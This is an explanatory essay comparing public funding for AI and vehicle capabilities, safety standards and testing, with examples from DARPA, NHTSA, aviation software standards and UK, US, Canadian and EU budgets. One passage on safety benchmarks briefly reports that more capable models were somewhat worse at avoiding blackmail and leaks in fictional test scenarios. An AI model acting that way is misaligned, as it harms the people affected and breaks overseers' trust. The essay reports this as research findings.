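# Should public money fund capabilities, safety standards or evaluation infrastructure?

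## What the three kinds of spending buy

A government that wants a powerful technology to be safe can pay to improve the technology, pay people to write the rules that products must meet, or pay for the means of testing those products. Self-driving vehicles, aircraft and artificial intelligence have each received all three kinds of public funding, in very different proportions. The choice affects how safe the technology becomes and which companies make it.

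Three programmes from 2004 and 2005 show how little these purchases have in common.

In October 2005 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, raced driverless vehicles across 132 miles of desert and paid the winning team $2 million. Staging the race cost about $7.8 million more, according to DARPA's report to Congress (DARPA, 2006). Five vehicles finished, whereas the best entrant in the first race, nineteen months earlier, had managed about 7 miles. By the end, the teams had working vehicles, DARPA had published technical papers for anyone to read, and more than a thousand people had volunteered their time to work on the problem. The race did not yield a product, and DARPA had not wanted one, because the aim was to energise engineers, as its director, Tony Tether, explained in Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*.

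That same year the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety rules, was crash-testing new cars and giving them one to five stars. *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a GAO audit report to Congress, describes the programme. The spending has produced a test method, results going back to the late 1970s and a rating for each model tested. Redesigned cars come out every year, so the ratings go out of date and NHTSA has to keep paying for tests.

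The third purchase was the text of a safety standard. Since 1992, aviation authorities had accepted a document called DO-178B as a way of showing that aircraft software is fit to fly. In December 2004 two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee to revise it. The committee ended up with seven documents to write or update (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*). The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, recognised the main one, DO-178C, in a circular that gives its date as 13 December 2011 (FAA, 2013). RTCA (2025) describes its method as consensus among industry, aviation authorities and academics, so public money can support such a committee simply by paying for officials' working hours.

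The race is an example of **capability funding**, which is public money that makes a technology more powerful, cheaper or available sooner. Other examples are development grants, free computing power and launch aid, a government loan for developing a new aircraft, which the maker repays from sales if it sells enough of them. DO-178C is a **safety standard**, a written specification of what a product or its maker must do to count as safe. Such standards can be legally binding or voluntary. The crash-test programme is **evaluation infrastructure**, the facilities, staff, data and methods that people use to test a product or measure how it has performed in use.

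### Where the categories run together

A wind tunnel blows air over a model aircraft while instruments measure the forces on it. Engineers use the readings to learn at what speed the wing stalls, which matters for safety, and which wing shape saves fuel, which matters commercially. Because the same readings serve both purposes, the tunnel's budget can't be split cleanly between safety and capability.

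DARPA's race has the same problem. The prize made up only about a fifth of the cost, and much of the rest went on assessing the vehicles. DARPA staff made 118 site visits, watched vehicles run a standard 200-metre course and held an eight-day qualifying event at a California speedway. By cost, this capability prize was largely a testing exercise. But spending on testing counts as safety spending only to the extent that the tests measure safety, and these tests mostly measured capability. Vehicles did well by staying on course, avoiding obstacles and finishing fast.

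Tests can also become standards. NHTSA ran its rated crash tests 5 miles per hour faster than the tests required by law, to reveal differences between cars. GAO reported that by 2005 NHTSA was raising the speed of the legally required frontal test to match, making the speed it had used to compare cars part of the minimum standard for all of them.

AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, may be the hardest spending to classify. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards body, launched a platform that grades AI models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A public score of this kind measures progress and gives developers a target to train towards. About a week later, NIST (2026) announced that it was joining the Genesis Mission, a national programme to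 accelerate AI innovation. Because one agency can work in all three categories, it is safer to classify spending by what it rewarded than by which agency spent the money.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The standard argument that the mix of spending matters, even if all three kinds can do some good, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that a ban on a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably fail, because there are many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. For some technologies, a single breach would be fatal. But governments do have some influence over how fast each technology advances, and perhaps over which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that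 reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this means getting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics ahead of biological weapons. On this view, work that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, except when it is done by countries one trusts.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, carried the idea over to research funding and regulation. They start from risk-increasing technologies, which do harm or could cause a catastrophe. Against these they set three kinds that reduce risk, which they define in *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*:

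- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. The radio-controlled emergency stop that DARPA issued to every semi-finalist is one.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and protect people from it, as a crash barrier beside a footpath does.
- Substitute technologies give similar benefits at less risk. A freight railway might stand in for a fleet of driverless trucks.

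Under this scheme some capability funding counts as risk reduction, since a government that pays for a better railway is making a technology more powerful. Whether standards and tests count depends on how broadly "technology" is defined. Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in a definition that includes methods and the design of institutions, and comparing the three kinds of spending requires a definition that broad. They also set two conditions: someone has to foresee or identify what a technology will do, and someone has to be able to change its timing. They found that both are sometimes possible.

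The first condition is the weakest. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, collected cases in which well-informed people disagree about how to classify a technology. A missile shield looks defensive, yet many analysts argued that it would make a first strike more tempting. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth hastening included superintelligence, because he thought it would help people manage the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now include it. He also objected that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a lock is worth having even though it does not stop a determined burglar.

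Nielsen does accept some clear cases among existing technologies, such as aircraft safety engineering. This suggests the concept is more useful for judging past spending on cars and aircraft, where accident records exist, than for choosing what to fund in a young field. *Differential safety progress*, meaning safety that improves faster than the capabilities that make it necessary, is narrower and easier to check. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats it formally as a choice of how much computing power to move from capability work to safety work.

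### Why companies supply too little independent testing

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer cannot easily keep from people who have not paid. A published crash rating is one example, because a million buyers can use the same rating and anyone can hear it from a neighbour without paying. A spillover is a benefit or harm that affects someone outside a transaction. For example, when a DARPA team's technical paper went online, a rival could copy the sensor layout for free.

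If a carmaker paid an outside laboratory to crash its cars and publish the results, it would bear the whole cost. If the cars did badly, it would get bad publicity. If they did well, buyers would have reason to distrust a test that the maker commissioned, and they could not compare the result with other brands unless those brands took the same test. Pedestrians also gain from safer cars, but they are not the customers. The same problem applies to AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) defines responsible development as keeping the risk of harm to users *or society* acceptably low, but only the users pay the developer.

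The market fails to supply test results that outsiders can trust and compare, even though companies test their own products, often extensively. US carmakers, for example, certify their own compliance with the federal standards. A former NHTSA official recalled in a speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety partnership, that the agency's engineers Jim Hackney and Ken Digges suggested crashing cars at 35 miles per hour and releasing the results so that consumers would pressure "reluctant and resistant" manufacturers.

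Private funders sometimes pay for testing that governments don't fund. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit that American car insurers fund, runs its own crash tests and publishes the results. Insurers have a reason to fund the tests because they also pay for the crashes. The case for publicly funded testing is stronger where nobody pays for accidents so directly.

For AI, governments set up their own testing bodies. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and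 NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Unpublished tests may still be useful to officials, but they are no longer a public good in the economist's sense, because buyers and rival developers learn nothing from them.

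### Whether the money changes anything

Even when there is a public need, public money may fund work that would have happened anyway. Suppose a government pays a carmaker $10 million for brake research, and the carmaker would have done $6 million of that work without the grant. The grant's *additionality*, the share of the funded work that would not have happened without it, is 40 percent.

*Crowding out* occurs when public spending causes a matching fall in private spending. For example, if a company pays $5 million a year to hire a test track and the government opens a free one, the company may cancel the hire and keep the money. The same amount of testing takes place, but taxpayers now pay for it.

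DARPA kept the public from paying twice by barring teams from charging their expenses to a government contract and letting them use government-funded resources only if every team could have them. But Volkswagen and the other sponsors of the winning Stanford team might still have put the same money into driverless vehicles without a race. Of the 195 applications, 160 came from teams that had not applied the year before. This is an encouraging but fairly weak sign that the race attracted new people, since a new team may consist of people already working in the field.

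Funders can have more effect by paying for work that others neglect. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, recommends that Congress and federal agencies fund the most promising areas directly. Respondents rated some areas, such as supply chain security, as important but hard to advance with $10 million over two years. Those areas may need large, long-term investments that usually only governments make.

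An *incumbent subsidy* is public support that goes to established firms without changing what they do, or that raises costs for new entrants. The brake grant would qualify if the carmaker had already planned all of the work. Support that works by raising entrants' costs is harder to spot because the established firms receive no payment. In aviation software, the committee behind DO-178C wanted to modernise the text "without raising the bar" and keep it compatible with the old version, which suited suppliers whose procedures already followed it. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) calls the standard an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means", and *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), takes the same position. But EASA requires an applicant who wants to use another method to ensure an equivalent level of software safety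 and get approval for each product. A newcomer with an unusual method probably pays more than an old supplier with a familiar one. The extra cost may be worth it if it prevents crashes, so a fair account has to consider both.

### Two questions for every programme

Judging whether a programme advanced safety faster than capability requires a measure of each over the same years and some reason to think that the programme made the difference. American road safety shows how much harder the second requirement is to meet. Deaths per 100 million miles of travel fell from 1.75 in 1993 to 1.48 in 2003, about 15 percent, and this rate already accounts for the growth in driving. The Department of Transportation credited seat belts, less drink-driving and vehicle safety programmes together, so the decline doesn't isolate the effect of crash ratings. The star ratings are more directly tied to the rating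 programme, but by 2004 most vehicles were getting four or five stars, so the ratings could show little further improvement.

A study of medical imaging has a neater design. In *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, Galasso and Luo compared patent applications on radiation safety with those on other qualities of the same kind of equipment, such as sharper images. After widely publicised radiation accidents, the safety applications rose relative to the others. This is close to a direct measure of differential safety progress, but patents reflect effort rather than injuries avoided, and the increase was driven by the accidents and press coverage, not public funds.

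The best evidence on whether a programme paid established firms for what they would have done anyway is a comparison with similar firms that got nothing, such as applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If no such comparison is available, it helps to have a firm's own budget from before the award, records of how much money went to newcomers, and figures on what small companies spend to comply with a rule compared with large ones. Agencies seldom collect any of this. DARPA reported applications, miles driven and press coverage, all of which measure activity.

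A programme can do well on one question and badly on the other. The desert race, for example, attracted many new people but rewarded almost nothing but capability.

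## How the mix changes the balance between safety and capability

A government that can fund capabilities, standards or testing needs a way to add up their effects, and a short formula will do. The formula is only an illustration, and all the numbers used in it below are invented, but it helps show which guesses matter.

Suppose a government spends x million pounds on test tracks. Multiplying x by the additionality, a, gives the amount that pays for new work. Each million pounds of new work yields s points of safety and c points of capability, because engineers also use a test track to make cars faster. The added capability has a cost, since a faster car needs better brakes. Let λ (lambda) be the extra safety that one point of capability makes necessary. Each million pounds of new work is then worth s − λc. Repeating this for each category i and adding up the results gives:

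Net effect = Σ xᵢ aᵢ (sᵢ − λcᵢ)

A positive total means differential safety progress.

Additionality normally lies between 0 and 1, so it changes the size of an effect but can't turn harm into benefit. A grant for a dangerous product does the least harm when the company would have done all the work anyway, although taxpayers then get nothing for their money. The new work helps if λ is below s/c, the safety yield divided by the capability yield, and harms if λ is above it.

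### Spending £100 million in two markets

In a crowded market, private investors already pay for most of what a capability grant would fund, so the grant adds little. Many people use the product, so each added point of capability requires another point of safety. In a young market, few investors are interested, so grants pay mostly for new work. Prototypes stay on closed tracks, so extra capability creates little danger yet. But there is also little to test, and nobody knows enough to write a good standard.

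| Market | Spending | Additionality (a) | Safety (s) | Capability (c) | Net effect per £1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded, λ = 1 | Capability funding | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Crowded, λ = 1 | Safety standards | 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Crowded, λ = 1 | Evaluation infrastructure | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Young, λ = 0.25 | Capability funding | 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Young, λ = 0.25 | Safety standards | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
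| Young, λ = 0.25 | Evaluation infrastructure | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.675 |

Applying the formula literally would put the whole budget into the highest-scoring category. Real programmes have limited staff and sites, so suppose that testing can use at most £60 million and standards at most £20 million.

In the crowded market, the best plan spends up to both limits and scores 180 points. The government should keep the last £20 million, because spending it on capability would lower the score by 8 points. In the young market, the best plan puts all £100 million into capability and scores 90 points. The plan for the crowded market would score only about 50 points in the young one.

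The answer for the young market depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.33 instead of 0.25, testing does as well as capability funding. At 0.5, capability funding achieves nothing, and at 1 the same £100 million loses 180 points. Additionality matters less. If it drops below 0.675 for capability funding, testing becomes the better use of the money, but capability grants still do some good. In the crowded market, capability funding comes last even if λ is zero.

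So the case for capability funding in a young market depends on a guess about λ, which probably rises when a product moves from the track to the road. A government that starts with capability grants would need some evaluation infrastructure from the beginning to notice that change.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the same trade-off more formally. Competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A 1 percent increase in computing power raises safety by α percent if it goes to safety, and performance by β percent if it goes to performance. But each 1 percent of extra performance also lowers safety by θ percent, so θ plays much the same role as λ. When the developers are identical, making computing power cheaper for all of them reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, that threshold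 is 1. A general subsidy for computing power could therefore improve or reduce safety, and a finance ministry is unlikely to know whether θ is above the threshold.

### Directing research with taxes and subsidies

The yields s and c depend on what researchers choose to work on, and governments can influence that choice. The standard economic model comes from climate policy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy with a clean sector and a dirty one, in which each scientist chooses which sector's machines to improve. Larger markets and higher prices attract scientists, and each improvement builds on earlier ones. Because the dirty sector starts ahead, it keeps attracting research until the environment collapses.

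A carbon tax alone could redirect the scientists, but it would have to be high enough to do needless economic damage. The best policy in the model uses a tax to cut current emissions and a research subsidy to change what scientists work on. If clean and dirty products are close substitutes, both measures can be temporary, because researchers stay with clean technology once it is far enough ahead. Delay is expensive because the gap between the sectors keeps growing.

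There is evidence that research responds to prices. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and colleagues studied car-industry patents across 80 countries and found that firms facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms also tended to continue with whichever kind they had worked on before.

The model fits safety best where a safe design can replace a dangerous one, because a subsidy might then end once the safe design is ahead. Where safety is an addition to the risky product, as brakes are to a car, the subsidy has to continue for as long as capability keeps growing. The model also implies that subsidies are only half the recommended policy. The other half would make unsafe products more expensive to sell, for example through legal liability or a binding standard.

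The harm from delay is a reason to doubt the young-market plan above, which counts the effects of a single budget and ignores what comes later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models AI safety research as a stock of knowledge that reduces every later danger, so knowledge acquired early protects for longer. In a scenario that assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, cuts the chance to 51 percent. Those percentages follow from the paper's starting judgements about risk, but the argument for spending early doesn't depend on them.

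### How much new work the money buys

Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so a government that suddenly wants more research is bidding for roughly the same people. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found from US wage data that federal research spending raised pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence. Mining and civil engineers, whose work was less tied to defence, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on his findings. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

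That correction would cut the additionality of capability grants in the young market from 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.69. Testing overtakes capability funding once that figure falls below 0.675, so scarce talent alone might change the plan. If testing programmes hire from the same pool, their additionality falls too, and capability funding may stay ahead.

Goolsbee also found that firms without federal money had to pay the higher wages, so public spending crowded out some private research. The formula misses this effect because it treats the three categories as independent. A large capability programme could make safety engineers more expensive for everyone else. Training more people would ease the problem. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer, 2001) discusses the choice between paying for more research and paying for more researchers.

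Public safety funding can also pay for work that companies would have done anyway, because some already have good reasons to invest. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies running chatbots. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full benefit of a safer model. This suggests that a safety grant to the supplier would fund more new work than one to the agencies. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures such as bad advice, but not catastrophes.

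Public funding for exploratory research probably has even higher additionality. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies undersupply this research because of spillovers and upfront costs, and that public grants are therefore essential. By the same logic, governments have little reason to pay a leading company for routine safety work on its next release.

### When people spend added safety on speed

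Safety spending can achieve less than expected, even if all of it is new, because people who feel safer may take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation.

The classic study is Sam Peltzman's from 1975. In the 1960s the US government had required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman argued that drivers drove less carefully in response, so extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it. His most confident conclusion, quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate."

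Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect:

- Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to other studies in which seat belts and federal standards substantially reduced occupant deaths.
- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits were far larger.
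- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.
- Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found that offsetting was important, although their estimates were imprecise.

According to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, most tests up to the mid-2000s found some offsetting, but they used aggregate figures. Such figures can't show whether the people in the safer cars were the ones driving faster. The most likely reading is that ordinary drivers offset only part of the safety benefit.

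Racing drivers may offset the entire benefit of safety improvements by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have more to gain from speed than commuters do, because driving faster might win them a race rather than just get them home a few minutes earlier. Companies competing to release a product first are probably closer to racing drivers in this respect.

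Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager and colleagues built to study competition between AI developers. If researchers discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every developer, a developer that keeps its performance plans unchanged will have a safer product. But it could instead build a more powerful product at the old level of risk. Because a developer that doesn't do this may lose to a rival that does, competition can eliminate the whole safety gain.

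Developers who are already pushing performance as far as is practical can't convert safety into speed, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Small safety discoveries are therefore most reliable among reckless developers. Moderately careful developers have been holding back, and a small discovery gives them a reason to push performance further, so only a large one is sure to reduce risk.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. People in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises research in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. So although giving grants to newcomers avoids subsidising incumbents, it could also intensify the race.

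In the formula, risk compensation lowers s. If developers in the crowded market offset half the safety gain from testing by taking more risk, testing's net effect falls from 2.4 to 0.8 per million pounds, and standards become the better use of money. If they offset all of it, testing does net harm because it still advances capabilities. A binding standard limits risk compensation if it covers the behaviour that people would change. The 1960s rules covered the car but left drivers free to drive faster.

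### When safety work raises capability

Money labelled "safety" may pay for capability. The two are hard to tell apart in AI because a more capable model also does better on many safety tests.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how much safety benchmarks overlap with general capability in chat models of that time, such as Llama 3. They combined the models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order and −100 percent the reverse. The correlation with capability was 82 percent for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, 81 percent for TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 79 percent for MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversation. For comparison, the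 maths sections of two American college entrance exams correlate with each other at about 82 percent.

On other benchmarks, more capable models scored worse. They were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back (−67 percent on the safety score) and knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon (−88 percent). Around half of the safety benchmarks overlapped heavily with capability.

These correlations compare finished models, so they don't show how much capability a pound of safety research produces. But they give a funder two reasons for caution. A safety score that rises with capability will probably improve anyway, so paying to raise it adds little. A developer can also raise it by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues named grant applications as one source of the confusion, since researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

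The problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of their own kind. Scores on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests were negatively related to capability. A popular bias test resembled reasoning tests more than other bias tests, and companies often report no other measure of bias for recent commercial releases. The exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or refuse harmless ones, which measured something distinct from capability.

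Tests of what models do, rather than what they know, show a less clear relationship between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when more models were included, so it may be specific to the original group. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety.

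By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. Many dangers in that setting come from misunderstanding the task, which more capable models do less often.

A funder therefore can't rely on the word "safety" in a benchmark's name. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting every new safety test's correlation with capability, and a government could make that a condition of its grants at little cost. The overlap between safety and capability considerably affects the formula's result. If testing in the crowded market yielded four points of capability instead of one, its net effect would fall from 2.4 to zero.

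### The case for capability funding

So far capability has mostly appeared as a cost. Its defenders have three good arguments.

Safer designs are often new designs. A government could require energy-absorbing steering columns only after somebody had invented one. Jensen and colleagues note that performance and safety may rise together where customers insist on both, as buyers of self-driving cars probably would. This means a higher s in the formula. Raising s from 2 to 5 in the crowded market makes capability funding beneficial, but only by 0.2 per million pounds, because companies would have done most of the work anyway. In the young market, the same change raises the net effect from 0.9 to 3.6. The argument for funding capabilities is therefore strong for new technologies that investors neglect, provided that the money rewards the safety of the design and not just speed, as a prize for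 finishing fast like DARPA's does.

Delay also causes deaths once a technology performs better than people do. Peltzman made this case about medicines in 1973, when he studied a 1962 law that required US regulators to approve claims about a drug's effectiveness before anyone could sell it. Patients died waiting for drugs that might have helped them, and Peltzman argued that the harm from delay far exceeded the benefits, as Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* describes.

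The American death rate in 2003 was 1.48 per 100 million miles. If an automated car with a rate of 1.00 could take over 10 billion miles of driving a year, each year of delay would lead to 48 more deaths. But if the car's true rate were 2.00, introducing it a year early would cause 52 more deaths. Only testing can distinguish the two cases, so the argument supports funding evaluation infrastructure as much as capability. The benefit of a capability grant also depends on how much it speeds up development. A grant that brings the safer car forward by two months saves 8 lives instead of 48. Where the delay comes from a slow approval process, as it did with medicines, hiring more examiners may save more time than a development grant.

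The third argument is that a state with no domestic industry may have little say over how foreign companies build their products, and its officials may lack the expertise to write standards or run tests. The formula leaves this out, but it is easy to add. Spending the spare £20 million on capability in the crowded market loses 8 points. If the resulting access and expertise made the £60 million testing programme just 6 percent more effective, the gain would outweigh that loss.

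Models of international competition are less encouraging. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to control its risks. When rivals are moderately hostile, the trailing state holds off unless it catches up, so a subsidy that helps it catch up could prompt it to deploy. Jensen and colleagues found that narrowing the gap between competitors reduces safety when better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. They also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because the developer gets far enough ahead that it can be careful. That result assumes the reward for winning is fixed, and the policy would shut out almost everyone else. A country trying to build up a trailing industry is more likely to be able to afford a smaller subsidy, which can reduce safety.

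Governments also have other sources of influence. A country that makes no airliners can still put pressure on manufacturers by threatening not to certify their planes, because they want access to its market. The threat is weaker when the product is an AI model that anyone can download from abroad.

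## How governments have divided the money

Governments spend far more on making AI capable than on testing it. The British government split its spending on self-driving vehicles more evenly, and in American aviation the safety regulator has a bigger budget than the agency that researches better aircraft. Budget documents don't sort spending into capabilities, standards and evaluation, so these comparisons depend a good deal on how the person making them classifies the spending.

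### AI in Britain

AISI's budget is the easiest to find. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set aside £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years to 2029/30. DSIT (2025) describes this as enough to "maintain current operations". With inflation of 2 percent a year, the last £60 million would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. By contrast, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, gets 13 percent more in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency gets more than twice as much.

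Most of the capability money comes from two announcements. The 2025 spending review provided £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme to build up the AI industry and use AI in public services. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI's £240 million comes out of that £2 billion, so adding the two would count AISI twice. The same article lists a twentyfold expansion of public computing power for AI research, £48 million for PhD students, and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit meant to help "national AI champions" emerge. These also appear to come from the £2 billion.

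UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030 is harder to classify. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* says it includes work UKRI does on DSIT's behalf. Some of that work may well belong to the Action Plan, but the press release doesn't give the size of the overlap. It also repeats the £137 million for AI in scientific discovery that the government announced in November 2025 and the £36 million for a Cambridge supercomputer that it announced in January 2026.

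For every pound that goes to AISI, about £7 goes to the rest of the Action Plan. Adding UKRI's money raises this to £14 if none of it overlaps with the plan. Not all of this is capability funding, since one of UKRI's six priorities is "responsible and trustworthy AI".

### AI in the United States

The American testing centre, CAISSI, is much smaller. Budget documents call it by its earlier name, CAISI. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The centre's funding is therefore less protected than NIST's AI work as a whole, because Congress set no minimum for it. The centre also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund. This brings its funding for the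 year to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* by two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the new total at $27 million. The totals differ because the $17 million increase for NIST's AI work includes a $947,000 adjustment to existing budgets, which the NIST officials count towards the centre's budget and the committee does not. Of the new money, about $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The centre had stopped publishing by November.

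Congress hasn't approved any of this. The House Appropriations Committee passed its version on a party-line vote in May (Bloomberg Government, *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod*, 2026) and sent it to the full House as *H.R. 8845* (2026). It would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to the committee's Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own bills on 12 November. They would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026). These totals don't show how much the testing centre would get.

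In early December the two chambers were still negotiating, and temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Temporary funding usually holds agencies to the previous year's level, so the centre can't yet count on the increase.

In April, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Congress a letter asking for more money for NIST's AI work, including the testing centre (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the software company Workday and a software trade association. They may want customers to trust AI products more, or they may hope the government will pay for tests they would otherwise have to buy themselves, which would crowd out private spending.

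For capabilities, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, requested $655.2 million for AI in 2027. Then in July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science. The money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies while total federal science funding is set to fall, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The pledge therefore at least partly reallocates existing budgets, and it probably includes some of the $655.2 million the NSF requested.

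### Canada and the European Union

Canada offers the clearest comparison because its government announced all three kinds of spending on the same day in April 2024. *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute* (Hemmadi, 2024) lists C$2 billion for computing power, C$200 million to help businesses adopt AI, C$100 million for AI start-ups, C$50 million for a safety institute and C$5.1 million to enforce a proposed AI law. The first three fund capabilities and total 46 times the safety institute's funding.

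The EU's largest commitment is InvestAI, a plan announced in February 2025 through which the European Commission hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors. It includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. For evaluation, the Commission, national governments and other partners committed about €220 million in 2023 to facilities where companies can test AI products for hospitals, farms, factories and cities.

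### Self-driving vehicles

The UK government's *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a brochure from about 2020, includes a timeline of investments. It lists research funding of £31 million in 2014 for trials in four cities, £29 million in 2016 and £93 million in 2017. In 2018 it lists another £32.6 million for research projects, £41 million for pilot services and £17 million for simulation, which brings the research total to £243.6 million. Testbeds, the tracks and roads where developers try out vehicles, received £102 million in 2017 and £32.4 million in 2018, a total of £134.4 million. Simulation is a way of testing vehicles, so it belongs with the testbeds. Moving it there makes the totals £226.6 million for capability and £151.4 million for evaluation.

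Some of this money came from the companies themselves. Elsewhere, the brochure gives £240 million as the combined research spending of government, industry and academia, almost exactly the total of the timeline's research lines. It puts testbed spending at nearly £200 million including industry's share, well above the timeline's figure. The research lines therefore seem to include private contributions, while the testbed lines seem to leave out at least some of them. If companies paid for a third of the research, the government itself spent about as much on capability as on evaluation.

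In a later round, announced in August 2022, the government gave more weight to rules. The £100 million package included £60 million for commercial services and £34 million for safety research to inform detailed legislation.

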